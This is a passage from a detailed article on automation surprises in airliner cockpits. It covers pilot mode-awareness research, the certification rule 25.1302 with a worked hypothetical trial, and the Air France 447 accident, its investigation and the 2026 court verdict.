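| Abort a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which would have pushed the thrust levers forward again |
| Predict the two main mode labels during take-off | 12 named only one, and 3 named neither |
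| State the altitude below which go-around mode becomes available | 15 did not know it |
| Leave approach mode after the aircraft has locked on to the landing signals | 3 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

The researchers also removed the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway. Its indication disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice. About half could explain the consequences.

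Experience helped with only a few tasks. One involved vertical speed mode, in which the 737 changes mode by itself if the crew demand too steep a climb. All 6 trainees and 5 of the 14 experienced pilots failed to predict this. Several pilots were surprised by the gaps in their knowledge, and one said he had never thought about the situation. Pilots who rely on a few familiar modes may fly for years without discovering what they misunderstand about the others.

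Sarter and Woods tested a small group of volunteer pilots in situations deliberately chosen because earlier pilots had found them difficult, so these figures are not error rates for normal flying. Many results also rest on what pilots said they would do. Some who forgot the autothrottle argued afterwards that they would have held the levers back. The researchers doubted this, because a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them.

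Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, described three conditions under which surprises are most likely: the automation acts without an immediate command, the pilots have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing or will do. All three were present at Nagoya, where the stabiliser moved by itself, the pilots misunderstood the override and no alarm sounded. At San Francisco, the pilot's action led to the change to HOLD, but he had not asked for it, and a small label was the only sign.

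When automation does something unexpected, crews usually notice it from how the aircraft behaves, and seldom from the displays. Close to the ground, that can leave too little time to recover. Woods and Sarter therefore objected when designers defended a system by saying it had "performed as designed". In their view, people and automation form a single system, and the design must be judged by how well that system works.

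### How common the surprises are

Accident records are a poor guide to how often automation surprises pilots, because most surprises end harmlessly and nobody reports them, so researchers have mainly had to ask pilots. In Wiener's survey, about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the type agreed that the automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods put the same statement to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and about two thirds agreed. Only 135 of the 887 pilots who received the questionnaire replied, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. Familiarity evidently helps, since 42% of pilots who had flown another automated type agreed, compared with 72% of those new to automated cockpits.

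A better estimate of frequency came from Robert de Boer and Karel Hurts, who surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots in a study published in 2017. The pilots reported an automation surprise about three times a year on average. The aircraft ended up in an undesired state, such as at the wrong speed or altitude, in fewer than 10% of the cases reviewed. For a pilot who makes 400 flights a year, three surprises would mean one about every 130 flights. The estimate depends on pilots' memories and on what they count as a surprise, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

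Even so, it suggests that surprises are far more frequent than the serious failures in a safety assessment. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would have about four surprises per 1,000 hours, while the limit for a major failure condition is about one per 100,000 hours. The comparison is loose, because that limit covers a single condition and surprises have many causes, most of them trivial. But manufacturers must estimate how often the rare failures will occur, and they don't have to do this for correct behaviour that pilots misread.

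Pilots also made mode errors and were surprised by the automation when they flew complete simulated trips in the more advanced Airbus A320. As late as 2013, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group made 18 recommendations on flight path management. Its accident figures are compatible with the Dutch survey. Surprises are common and usually harmless, but mode errors are common among the few flights that end in an accident.

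### What the FAA's team concluded in 1996

The Nagoya accident led the FAA to examine breakdowns between crews and automation across the industry. Its Human Factors Team included specialists from NASA and the European authorities, and Woods and Sarter also took part. The foreword to the FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) called the accident a stark example of such a breakdown and said the problem was not limited to one manufacturer, airline or region.

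The team made 51 recommendations, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1997). It found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what the automation could do and how it behaved. The journalist David Learmount reported that the team also severely criticised ineffective training and the lack of regulatory guidance on cockpit design.

Certification then examined the cockpit largely item by item. The manufacturer showed that the autopilot, the displays and the warnings each met their own requirements. The team concluded that this process did not look closely enough at human performance. According to FlightGlobal, the team proposed, among other things, that regulators evaluate cockpit designs for their susceptibility to "design-induced error", meaning mistakes that the design encourages.

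The trim warning on the A300-600 shows how item-by-item certification can go wrong. Airbus originally gave the aircraft a sound, the "whooler", that warned of stabiliser movement whether or not the autopilot was on. British regulators found that it sounded too much during the last moments of an automatic landing and asked for a reduction. British investigators told the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission that Airbus responded by silencing it whenever the autopilot was in command. This solved the alarm problem but removed the one alert that might have told the crew at Nagoya, in a dark cockpit, that the autopilot was trimming against them. To foresee this, somebody would have had to consider the alarm, the override and the go-around mode together, with a confused pilot at the controls.

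Such an evaluation is harder than a check of single items, because the number of possible combinations is very large and there is no agreed limit for how confusing a cockpit may be. The team also expected resistance, because the industry is reluctant to pay for changes that have no strong link to an accident. The team warned that more accidents could happen without action soon.

The team's work helped lead to rule 25.1302, on cockpit design and crew error, but a new design rule does not normally apply to designs that are already approved. The Boeing 777 received its type certificate in 1995, a year before the team reported.

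## The flight-deck design rule on crew error

Paragraph 25.1302 requires a manufacturer to show that trained pilots can work safely with the cockpit equipment and that it helps them deal with the mistakes they will sometimes make. EASA adopted the rule in 2007, eleven years after the FAA's Human Factors Team reported. The FAA adopted a nearly identical one in May 2013, two months before the accident at San Francisco.

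Older requirements also addressed crew error, but only in general terms. One requires equipment to suit its intended function, and another requires that pilots be able to work without unreasonable concentration or fatigue. According to the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), the circular that explains the US rule, regulators used to accept some design features known to contribute to errors because they expected training or procedures to reduce the risk. The FAA now considers this approach often inappropriate. EASA took the same view in its 2007 guidance but saw a limit to what design should do. For example, a pilot misunderstanding a controller's instruction does not mean that every aircraft needs a text link to air traffic control.

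### The four requirements

The eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* covers equipment that pilots use from their normal seats to operate the aircraft. The manufacturer must show that qualified pilots trained on this equipment can safely perform all the tasks associated with its function. It must show this for each item "individually and in combination" with the others, which addresses the Human Factors Team's complaint that certification examined cockpits largely item by item.

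Subparagraph (a) requires the flight deck to provide the controls and information the crew needs for its tasks. EASA conceded that this may seem obvious, but a review of CS-25 had found no such requirement.

Subparagraph (b) requires controls and information to be clear, and precise enough for the task without being so precise that they are hard to read. They must be as easy to reach as the urgency and frequency of their use demand, so an emergency control should not sit several menus deep. Where safety depends on it, the crew must also be able to see what their action did to the aircraft. For instance, if a pilot presses a button to open a valve, the display may have to show that the valve has opened.

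Subparagraph (c) deals most directly with automation surprise. Equipment behaviour that matters to the crew's tasks must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene. The FAA explains that pilots should be able to know what the system is doing and why, and what it will do next in foreseeable circumstances, but do not need to know the computer code. For autopilot modes, both regulators recommend a simple design and a clear indication whenever a mode changes by itself. They also advise that the action for engaging or disengaging a mode should not depend on which mode is active. The A300-600 at Nagoya conflicted with this advice because pushing the control column disconnected the autopilot in most modes but not in go-around mode.

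To intervene, pilots have to recognise that they need to act, choose an action, carry it out and check the result. When a controller assigns a new altitude, for example, the pilots need to know the current mode, which ways of complying it allows, how to select one, and how to tell whether it is working.

Subparagraph (c) does not cover systems that run with little or no crew involvement, such as electronic engine controls. The FAA relies on other paragraphs of Part 25 for those. This exclusion can matter because a system that pilots never operate can still surprise them when it malfunctions.

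Subparagraph (d) starts from the premise that well-trained crews using well-designed equipment will make errors. To the extent practicable, the equipment must help them manage the errors that a manufacturer can reasonably expect in service. These are errors that crews have already made with similar equipment, or that specialists can predict from what they know about human performance. EASA's 2007 guidance gives three ways to comply, in a rough order of preference:

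- The crew can detect the error or recover from it.
- The effects of the error are evident to the crew, and the aircraft can still fly and land safely.
- The design discourages the error, for example with a guard over a switch, or prevents its effects.

Prevention comes last, probably in part because too many protections can stop pilots from using their judgement in a situation the designer did not foresee. Both regulators warn of this, and add that pilots may work around protections that get in their way every day. For example, several guards on an engine shutdown switch would prevent accidental shutdowns but could delay a pilot who urgently needed to shut the engine down.

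Many errors also cannot be prevented. If a pilot selects 7,000 feet when the controller said 11,000, the autopilot has no information about the conversation. One of the pilots has to notice the wrong figure on the display.

The US rule excludes errors that result from poor manual flying skill, malice or recklessness, and anything done under violence or threat. EASA aimed at the same result by assuming that the crew act "in good faith". A deliberate act can still count as an error. For example, if pilots ignore a genuine alert because similar alerts have often sounded for no reason, the FAA treats this as a mistake that the design may have contributed to. At San Francisco, the rule would have covered the pilot's misunderstanding of the autothrottle but not any weakness in his manual flying.

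### From a list of tasks to a certification plan

The manufacturer first lists the systems and features the crew uses, states what each one is for, and identifies the related tasks. The statements of purpose have to be specific. The FAA would not accept that a new display is meant to "enhance situation awareness", because a terrain map and a basic flight display both do that in different ways. The manufacturer should also state what decisions it expects pilots to make from the information, and whether it assumes they have any abilities beyond their normal qualifications.

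It then grades each feature in three respects:

- **Novelty**: whether the feature brings new technology, new procedures or a new way of interacting with a system, or changes what the crew are responsible for.
- **Complexity**: how complicated the feature is for the crew, such as the number of items on a display or of functions on one knob.
- **Integration**: how far the feature depends on other systems that the crew use, or affects them.

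The guidance gives no numerical scale for these grades. The manufacturer and the regulator discuss the grades and agree on which features need extra scrutiny. A feature that is new but simple usually needs less scrutiny than one that is new and complex.

Next, the manufacturer draws up a matrix that matches each feature with the requirements that apply to it and with a method of showing compliance. The guidance describes five methods.

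| Method | What the manufacturer does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | Compares the feature with one that a regulator has already approved | Features from two different aircraft may clash in one cockpit |
| Design description | Submits drawings, layouts or the principles behind the design | Usually only supports other evidence |
| Analysis | Works out on paper or by computer, for example, whether pilots can see every instrument | The regulator may ask for proof that the method is valid |
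| Evaluation | Has people try the design in a mock-up, simulator or aircraft | The equipment may differ from the final design, and the regulator is usually absent |
| Test | Does the same with equipment that matches the final design, with the regulator present | Some conditions are too rare or too dangerous to produce in flight |

One requirement may need several of these methods. A mock-up can show whether short and tall pilots reach every control, but not whether they understand a mode, because it has no working functions. Simulators can reproduce failures that would be dangerous in the air. Flight tests are the most realistic method but give the manufacturer the least control over conditions, and the FAA suggests using them mainly to confirm what other methods have found.

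The results of this planning go into a certification plan. The FAA encourages manufacturers to involve it early to avoid spending money on a design it later rejects. If no training programme exists yet, manufacturers should document any feature or assumption that could affect training time or crew procedures, so that the officials who later approve the training can consider it.

### Pilots, scenarios and measurements

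The FAA's circular does not specify who should fly in these trials. The manufacturer proposes the participants and their prior training, subject to the regulator's approval. Company and government test pilots are obvious candidates because they are practised at finding and describing a design's weaknesses. But they know the aircraft far better than most of the pilots who will fly it, so airline pilots give better evidence of how an ordinary crew would respond.

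The scenarios should reflect the tasks on the manufacturer's list, include both normal and abnormal conditions, and account for possible errors. A crew dealing with a failure still has to navigate, talk to controllers and monitor the flight, so under the guidance, manufacturers should add the tasks created by the failure to the normal ones. A failure that pilots handle easily on its own may be much harder during a busy approach.

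Observers watch what the crew do during the trials. EASA revised its guidance in December 2023, and its *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-07* (2023) summarises the final changes. Manufacturers may now also collect psychophysiological data, such as heart rate, where this helps to confirm or complement the observations. EASA had proposed that manufacturers systematically film the trials, but after objections it accepted that guidance could not make this compulsory. A manufacturer that does not film must be able to show that its observers' records are complete without video.

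The manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance on the success criteria for each issue, and the regulator finds that the design complies if the data meet them. The data can be hard to interpret. According to the FAA, a trial without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too simple. If the crews do make errors, the design, procedures or training may need to change, but the scenario may also have been unrealistically hard, or the pilots may have had too little training beforehand. A manufacturer has an incentive to prefer explanations that leave the design unchanged, because longer training usually costs it less than new equipment.

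### A hypothetical new descent mode

Suppose a manufacturer wants to add a "crossing mode" to an airliner's autopilot. The pilot selects a point on the route and an altitude, and the autopilot calculates the descent. With 50 nautical miles to go, a groundspeed of 400 knots and 14,000 feet to lose, the aircraft has 7.5 minutes and must descend at about 1,870 feet per minute. If a tailwind makes the crossing impossible at a safe airspeed, the autopilot abandons it and switches to an existing speed mode.

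The crew have five tasks:

1. Select the point and the altitude, and check both.
2. Engage the mode.
3. Monitor whether the aircraft will reach the point at the right altitude.
4. Notice if the autopilot abandons the crossing, then extend the speed brakes or tell the controller.
5. Change or cancel the crossing if the controller gives a new instruction.

The mode is moderately novel. Pilots have used similar modes, but with this one they no longer calculate the descent rate themselves, so they may be slower to notice that the plan is failing. It is moderately complex because it can end without a pilot's command. It is highly integrated because it combines the stored route, the autopilot and the autothrottle. The manufacturer and the regulator agree to examine the automatic change to speed mode most closely.

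The manufacturer submits a statement of similarity for the altitude knob, which is the same as on an earlier aircraft. It also analyses how a pilot might select the wrong point, and adds a step in which the display draws the planned descent before the pilot confirms it. Only simulator tests can show whether crews will notice the automatic change.

The manufacturer recruits eight crews of airline pilots and gives them two hours of training on the mode. Each crew flies six descents. On the fourth, a tailwind builds up and the controller assigns a new runway just before the autopilot abandons the crossing. Observers record whether the crew notice the autopilot's change, how long this takes, and how high the aircraft is at the crossing point. Afterwards they ask each pilot separately what happened.

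Five crews notice the new label on the display within ten seconds and cross at the right altitude. The other three miss it and cross 800 to 1,500 feet too high. The pilots in two of these three crews believe until the end that the crossing mode is still active.

The manufacturer proposes a longer training course. The regulator objects that all three crews could explain the automatic change correctly before the trial, so more explanation would probably not have helped them. The manufacturer therefore changes the display to show the predicted altitude at the crossing point, and adds a message and a sound that warn the crew a minute before the autopilot would abandon the crossing. Eight new crews fly the same scenario, and all respond in time. The manufacturer repeats the scenario in a simulator with the final equipment and the regulator present, then checks the display in flight. The regulator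 finds that the mode complies.

### Why the rule sets no success rate

The regulator in this example approved the mode without a figure for how often crews will notice that the crossing has failed, and paragraph 25.1302 does not require one. The paragraph comes close to assessing the pilots and the automation as a team, and the FAA describes a system's behaviour as the result of interaction between the two. But the regulator finds only that the equipment's design supports a qualified crew in their tasks, without estimating how often the crew will succeed.

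Both regulators' main reason is that they know of no validated method for predicting the probability of crew errors, or all the sequences of events that may involve them. They also consider it infeasible to limit how often errors may occur in a trial. The hypothetical example suggests that a manufacturer could meet almost any such limit by choosing a quieter scenario. If the controller had not changed the runway, perhaps all of the first eight crews would have noticed the new label. A manufacturer may still use a quantitative method if it can show that the method is valid.

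This work is also meant to be "separate and distinct" from the system safety assessment. The separation is awkward because 25.1302(d) starts from the assumption that trained crews will make errors, while crew credit under 25.1309 lets the analyst assume that the same crews will correct a failure. A manufacturer could rely on both assumptions for a single warning. The guidance describes the two analyses as complementary, so the specialists could use errors from the simulator to challenge a crew action in the safety assessment, but they would have to compare the two deliberately.

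### How much a simulator trial can show

One objection to judging designs this way is that the trials are small. The table shows the chance that at least one crew in a trial will reveal a problem, depending on how many crews in service the problem would affect.

| Crews affected by the problem | Chance of seeing it with 8 crews | Chance of seeing it with 20 crews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 96% | Over 99% |
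| 1 in 10 | 57% | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 2% |

Trials of this size are therefore good for finding common problems, such as the inadequate label in the first version of the crossing mode, but they provide little evidence about rare ones, such as the 1-in-5,000 crew failures that mattered for the cabin pressure design.

The pilots' alertness is harder to correct for. Crews trying a new mode will watch it closely, but an airline pilot who has used it without trouble on 200 descents may not. Testing more crews would not solve this, because they would all know they were in a trial.

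The choice of scenarios has a similar weakness. The people who propose them have usually worked on the design, so they tend to test the failures and misunderstandings they have already thought of. Sarter and Woods avoided part of this problem in their 737 experiment by starting from surprises pilots had reported in service. Manufacturers can do the same for a feature that resembles an existing one, but there are no such reports for a truly new feature.

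Most of these effects make a design look better than it is, so a bad result in a trial is stronger evidence than a good one. Trials can also make a design look worse than it is, since pilots with two hours of training may do worse than they would after a year. More experience would not help much, though, with a label that crews fail to see while they are busy.

The best defence of the qualitative approach is that it shows why crews make errors. In the example, the interviews and observations pointed to the label, which the manufacturer could fix. The manufacturer could not have learned what to change from a failure rate of three in eight. However, a regulator could ask manufacturers to report how many crews failed, and in which scenarios, without setting a limit on failures. This would make it easier to compare designs and to see how much evidence supports a finding.

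Qualitative judgement also leaves room for regulators to disagree. In June 2018 CATA, a group of certification authorities for large transport aircraft, agreed that the practical methods for showing compliance with 25.1302 needed attention, and set up a working group to harmonise its members' interpretations of the rule.

### The 2023 revision and older aircraft

When EASA adapted its airliner guidance for helicopters, it also restructured and clarified the text. EASA's *Regular update of CS-25* (2022) proposed bringing these improvements back to large aeroplanes, along with lessons from recent certification projects. The revision kept the requirements the same in substance but expanded the advice on planning and scenario-based trials. It also covered how closely test equipment must represent the real aircraft and when a manufacturer may reuse evidence from an earlier approval. Of the 175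 comments on the wider package of changes, 98 concerned this topic.

The FAA has not made a matching revision. It lists its 2013 circular as active, and the rule in the eCFR still had its 2013 wording in August 2026. The two rules therefore remain closely aligned, but the European guidance on how to run a trial is now more detailed.

Each amendment to CS-25 applies to applications submitted after it takes effect (EASA, *CS-25 Amdt 28*, 2023), so neither the rule nor the revision covers older designs. A manufacturer can also carry much of an old cockpit into a new version of an aircraft, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Airliners often stay in service for more than 20 years, so many pilots still fly in cockpits designed before 25.1302 existed.

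## Air France 447: the crew as backup when automation disconnects

The crews at Nagoya and San Francisco misunderstood automation that was working. On Air France flight 447, from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected because they lost reliable airspeed data. Two copilots then had to fly an Airbus A330 by hand at 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud. Airbus's safety assessment relied on pilots to handle this failure. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing all 228 people aboard.

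### From blocked probes to impact

An airliner's computers calculate its airspeed from the pressure inside Pitot probes, small heated tubes that point forwards, and the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three probes feeding three separate calculations, and if one speed disagrees with the other two, the computers reject it. This protects against one faulty probe but not against weather that blocks several at once. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, ice crystals at high altitude can collect inside a probe faster than its heater can clear them. The readings usually recover within a minute or two.

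The captain had left for a rest about eight minutes before the probes iced up. The copilot in the right seat, who was flying, had 807 hours on the type. The copilot in the left seat, who was monitoring, had 4,479.

| Time (UTC) | Altitude | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 35,000 ft | The autopilot disconnects, then the autothrust. The copilot flying takes over and raises the nose |
| 2:10:16 | climbing | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
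| 2:10:36 | about 37,000 ft | The left display shows the correct speed again, 223 knots |
| 2:10:51 | about 37,500 ft | A continuous stall warning begins. The copilot flying selects full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| Shortly after 2:11 | about 38,000 ft | The aircraft reaches its highest point |
| 2:11:42 | about 35,000 ft | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet per minute, and the stall warning stops |
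| 2:13:32 | about 10,000 ft | The copilot flying says that they are about to reach this level |
| 2:14:28 | sea level | The recordings end |

At one point the aircraft climbed at 7,000 feet per minute, which it could do at that height only by losing speed. As it slowed, its wings needed a larger angle of attack, the angle at which they meet the oncoming air, to produce the same lift. Beyond a certain angle, lift falls and the aircraft stalls. To recover, the pilots had to lower the nose and keep it down. The angle of attack passed 40 degrees, and every later valid reading was at least 35.

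The A330's flight control computers normally prevent a pilot from raising the nose this far. But they had switched to alternate law, a mode without that protection, because the airspeed readings were inconsistent.

The original failure was brief, with the left display wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61. When the BEA simulated the first 50 seconds without pilot inputs, the aircraft slowly rolled to one side, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed. The copilots had to keep the wings level and do very little else.

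### What the "major" grade assumed

Airbus had graded a sudden fall in several indicated speeds as major. It based this on service experience and on the principle that crews were trained in a procedure for the failure. The procedure works because an aircraft with a given pitch angle and thrust settles at a predictable speed, so pilots can fly safely without an airspeed display. They were expected to:

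1. Keep control of the aircraft by hand.
2. Recognise that the displayed speeds were inconsistent.
3. If safety was at risk, switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight directors from memory, and set a fixed pitch angle and thrust.
4. Look up more exact settings for level flight in a handbook, then identify the faulty source.

The second step was difficult because the A330's alert screen, known as ECAM, did not identify the cause of the problem. The computers had detected the inconsistent airspeeds, but the screen showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. One line gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger. Crew credit requires adequate warning, and these alerts made it clear that something was wrong but not which procedure to use.

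All three pilots had practised the procedure for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season. But Air France's exercise took place at low altitude, and the three speeds drifted together, so the alert screen showed no messages and pilots had to notice that the speed did not fit the pitch and thrust. Over the Atlantic, the crew faced many messages at once. Air France pilots told the BEA that they had expected the failure during the exercise and felt little or no surprise.

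The certification process did not require anyone to check whether this training supported the grade. EASA assumed that crews had basic flying skills and the training needed to apply the flight manual's procedures. European specialists who evaluated A330 training in 2004 saw no need for training on particular failure conditions. When EASA evaluated a procedure in a simulator, the manufacturer defined the scenario, and the pilots deliberately followed the procedure imprecisely to see whether it still worked. This tests whether a procedure works once a crew has chosen it, but not whether an unprepared crew would realise that it applies.

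### Thirteen earlier events

The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s and similar A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in every case. None of the crews applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, not even the steps they were supposed to know from memory.

None of these crews lost control either. Most held a normal cruise attitude or descended. Apart from deliberate descents, altitude generally varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and five crews descended after hearing it.

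Investigators also compared reports and statements from 17 similar events, two of which were among the 13. Several crews found the situation hard to analyse or could not decide which procedure to use with so many warnings. Others saw no point in a procedure for "unreliable" airspeed when they were sure the speeds were wrong. Many considered the stall warning inconsistent with what they saw.

Every crew landed safely, so the outcomes of these events supported the "major" grade, but the events contradicted the reasoning behind it. If none of 13 typical crews used the procedure, then at 95% confidence no more than about 21% of all crews would have used it. The safe landings were weaker evidence than they seemed, because 13 successes are also compatible with a loss of control in one event out of five. The true rate was probably much lower, but, as in the cabin pressure example, even one crew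 failure in 1,000 could breach the catastrophic limit.

One earlier event looked more like the accident. In November 2003 the probes of a TAM A330 iced up at 36,000 feet, and both pilots pulled back on their controls, one of them all the way. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the stall warning sounded several times. This crew responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The case was not among the 13 because investigators had no crew report.

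Because the grade was major, Airbus also did not have to notify EASA of the incidents. Airlines reported 16 of them to Airbus between February 2005 and March 2009, nine of them in 2008. Each time, Airbus concluded that the systems had worked as designed and kept the grade at major. EASA learned of two new cases in September 2008, after the airline Air Caraïbes had written to the French authority. It reviewed the problem with Airbus in December and March. On 30 March 2009, nine weeks before the accident, it confirmed the grade and decided against making new probes compulsory. Air France began replacing its probes voluntarily and modified its first aircraft on 30 May.

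### Startle

Startle is the involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense event. It can make a person's movements abrupt and disrupt their thinking for some seconds. The BEA considered it a likely explanation for the first large control movements. The copilot flying had been worried about the storms ahead and had wanted to climb above the cloud, and the autopilot's disconnection seemed to confirm his fears.

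Startle explains less well why the pilot flying kept making nose-up inputs long after the first shock. The BEA could only suggest that he may have been absorbed by the rolling motion, continued with his plan to climb, or feared that the aircraft was too fast. The copilot monitoring noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. But A330 pilots cannot easily see each other's sidestick inputs, and the copilot monitoring was also trying to understand the alert screen and calling the captain back.

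The flight directors may have made things worse. Their guidance bars disappeared when the measured speeds became inconsistent and returned automatically when two speeds agreed. They came back in vertical speed mode, with a target climb rate of 6,000 feet per minute at one point and 1,400 later. When the continuous stall warning began, the bars therefore called for a slightly higher nose. Neither pilot mentioned the change of mode. The procedure the crew did not use included switching the flight directors off.

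A group of specialists asked whether another crew would have done the same, to separate the weaknesses of these pilots from those of the system. They concluded that another crew would have responded similarly in some ways. Any crew would have been surprised, other crews had also failed to use the procedure, and others had dismissed brief stall warnings. It was harder to conclude that another crew would also have kept climbing.

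The group's findings weaken the idea of the crew as an independent backup. The safety assessment assumed that pilots would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the failure. On Flight 447, the unstable flight path made the failure harder to diagnose, and the crew's confusion made the flight path worse. The BEA compared this to a common failure mode, in which one cause defeats several protections at once.

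### Flying by hand at high altitude

Airline pilots fly by hand mostly around take-off and landing, and long-haul pilots do few of either. In the six months before the accident, the copilot at the controls had logged 368 hours but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. The other copilot had logged 204 hours, 11 take-offs and nine landings. An internal safety review at Air France had found that some long-haul pilots had poor handling skills.

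Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, where the air is thin and the margin between the normal angle of attack and the stall warning is small, so their difficulty was not only that old skills had faded. In alternate law, the aircraft responded much as usual in pitch, but in roll the sidestick now moved the control surfaces directly. The copilot at the controls overcorrected from side to side and had to learn how the aircraft handled during the emergency.

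Their stall training had the same gap. They had practised the approach to a stall at around 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning. The standard response at the time was to lower the nose and apply full thrust, and pilots expected to lose little height. At 38,000 feet the engines had little thrust to spare, so only a descent could restore the speed.

Reliable automation seriously limits how well the crew can act as a backup. It leaves pilots with less practice at flying by hand, and the situations in which it disconnects are often harder than those in which they normally fly by hand.

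### The stall warning

The second stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. They may not have registered it. Another alert, triggered because the aircraft had left its selected altitude, had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and this warning. Studies cited by the BEA suggest that people under a heavy workload tend to favour what they see over what they hear, and there was no specific visual sign of the stall once the limit speeds had disappeared from the displays. The copilots may instead have heard the warning and disbelieved it. It had sounded briefly twice just after the autopilot disconnected, and many pilots believed that an Airbus of this type could not stall.

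The stall warning then became misleading. It depended on the measured angle of attack, which the computers treated as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. In the deep stall, the airflow met the probes at such a steep angle that the measured speed fell below this limit, and the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the angle became valid again and the warning returned. Lowering the nose was correct, but it seemed to cause the warning, and raising the nose silenced it. At least twice, he responded to the warning by raising the nose.

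The stall had developed while the warning was sounding correctly, so this reversal did not cause it. By the time the warning first stopped, only an exceptionally determined crew who understood the situation could have recovered. But the reversal must have confused the captain, who came back at almost exactly that moment and heard the warning start and stop repeatedly.

### What a simulator evaluation could have revealed

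The A330 predates rule 25.1302, so Airbus did not have to run the kind of trials the rule now encourages. A trial with ordinary airline crews, an unannounced loss of airspeed in cruise and the real sequence of messages would very probably have shown that crews did not use the procedure. Even if 21% of crews had used it, the highest rate compatible with the earlier events, the chance that three crews in a row would do so was about 1%. Interviews afterwards could have identified the missing message and the confusing title. A trial with turbulence would probably also have shown crews dismissing brief stall warnings, and flight directors returning in a new mode.

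Such a trial could also have shown poor handling if the participants had been long-haul pilots with normal recent practice. Test pilots fly by hand far more, so using them might have hidden the problem.

Startle is harder to reproduce in a simulator, and a trial with only eight crews could easily have missed a complete loss of control.

Simulators of the time used flight test data that ended near the stall, so they could not faithfully represent the reversed stall warning or an A330 falling with an angle of attack of 40 degrees. Engineers could have found the problem without a simulator by asking what the warning would do if the measured speed fell below 60 knots in flight. But they would first have had to consider an aircraft that far outside its normal limits, a state the A330's protections were designed to make impossible.

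### Recommendations and changes

The BEA concluded that the crew had not behaved as the "major" grade assumed. It said that confirming the grade would require more study of how crews responded in service and, where necessary, improvements to training, displays and procedures. It wanted EASA to require regular practice in recognising stalls and recovering from them by hand, including at high altitude, and training that prepared crews for surprise. It also asked for reviews of how flight directors reappear and how the stall warning works at very low speeds, and asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display.

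Regulators acted first on the pitot probes, and in August 2009 EASA ordered airlines to replace the type fitted to the accident aircraft. The icing standard for the A330 had covered supercooled water droplets but not ice crystals, although Airbus's own tests went beyond that standard. The FAA and EASA added ice crystals to their requirements for new designs in 2014 and 2015.

Training changed more slowly. In 2013 the FAA required US airlines to train pilots in full stalls and recovery from unusual attitudes, mainly in response to an American accident in February 2009, and it later set standards for simulators that could represent a stall. EASA introduced similar training from 2015. Since 2014 European rules have also required manufacturers of new airliners to define a minimum training syllabus for pilots. EASA approves the syllabus alongside the design, which ties pilots' training more closely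 to what engineers assume about the crew.

These measures make the failure less likely and pilots better prepared for it. They do not change how a safety assessment treats crew action.

### The manslaughter case

French investigating judges dismissed the criminal case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal chamber sent both companies to trial in 2021. The trial court acquitted them in April 2023, finding some acts of imprudence but no indisputable causal link with the accident, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reported. Prosecutors appealed, and the new hearing ran from September to November 2025.

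On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), the city's court of appeal, convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists four faults by Airbus:

- It did not provide a general message explaining the origin of the failure on the alert screen.
- It had not introduced a new stall recovery procedure before the accident.
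- It kept the failure at "major" and so underestimated how serious it was.
- It was slow to inform airlines about the incidents.

The court found that Air France had not properly trained its pilots for the situation and had made too little use of its own crews' reports of probe icing in 2008 and 2009. It held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and it rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' errors had caused the accident. According to Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026), the court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

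That goes well beyond the accident investigation, which by law did not assign blame and which included the pilots' inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the causes. The two courts differed mainly over causation. To convict, the judges had to be certain that better information, training or displays would have helped the crew, which meant judging how pilots would have behaved. The trial court thought nobody could be certain of this, but the appeal court disagreed.

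The finding about the grade matters most for certification. The Cour d'appel de Paris reasoned that a "hazardous" grade would have allowed EASA to order changes to the procedure and training, and even to ground the aircraft. The choice of grade depended largely on whether pilots could cope. Before the accident, Airbus could point out that pilots had always coped, and EASA had agreed with the lower grade. The evidence against that grade was that crews were coping without the response on which it was based.

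Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which rules on points of law. Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the prosecutors' submissions and the 2019 dismissal. According to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, Air France said courts had already ruled out its criminal liability twice.

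## The Boeing 737 MAX: wrong assumptions about pilot response

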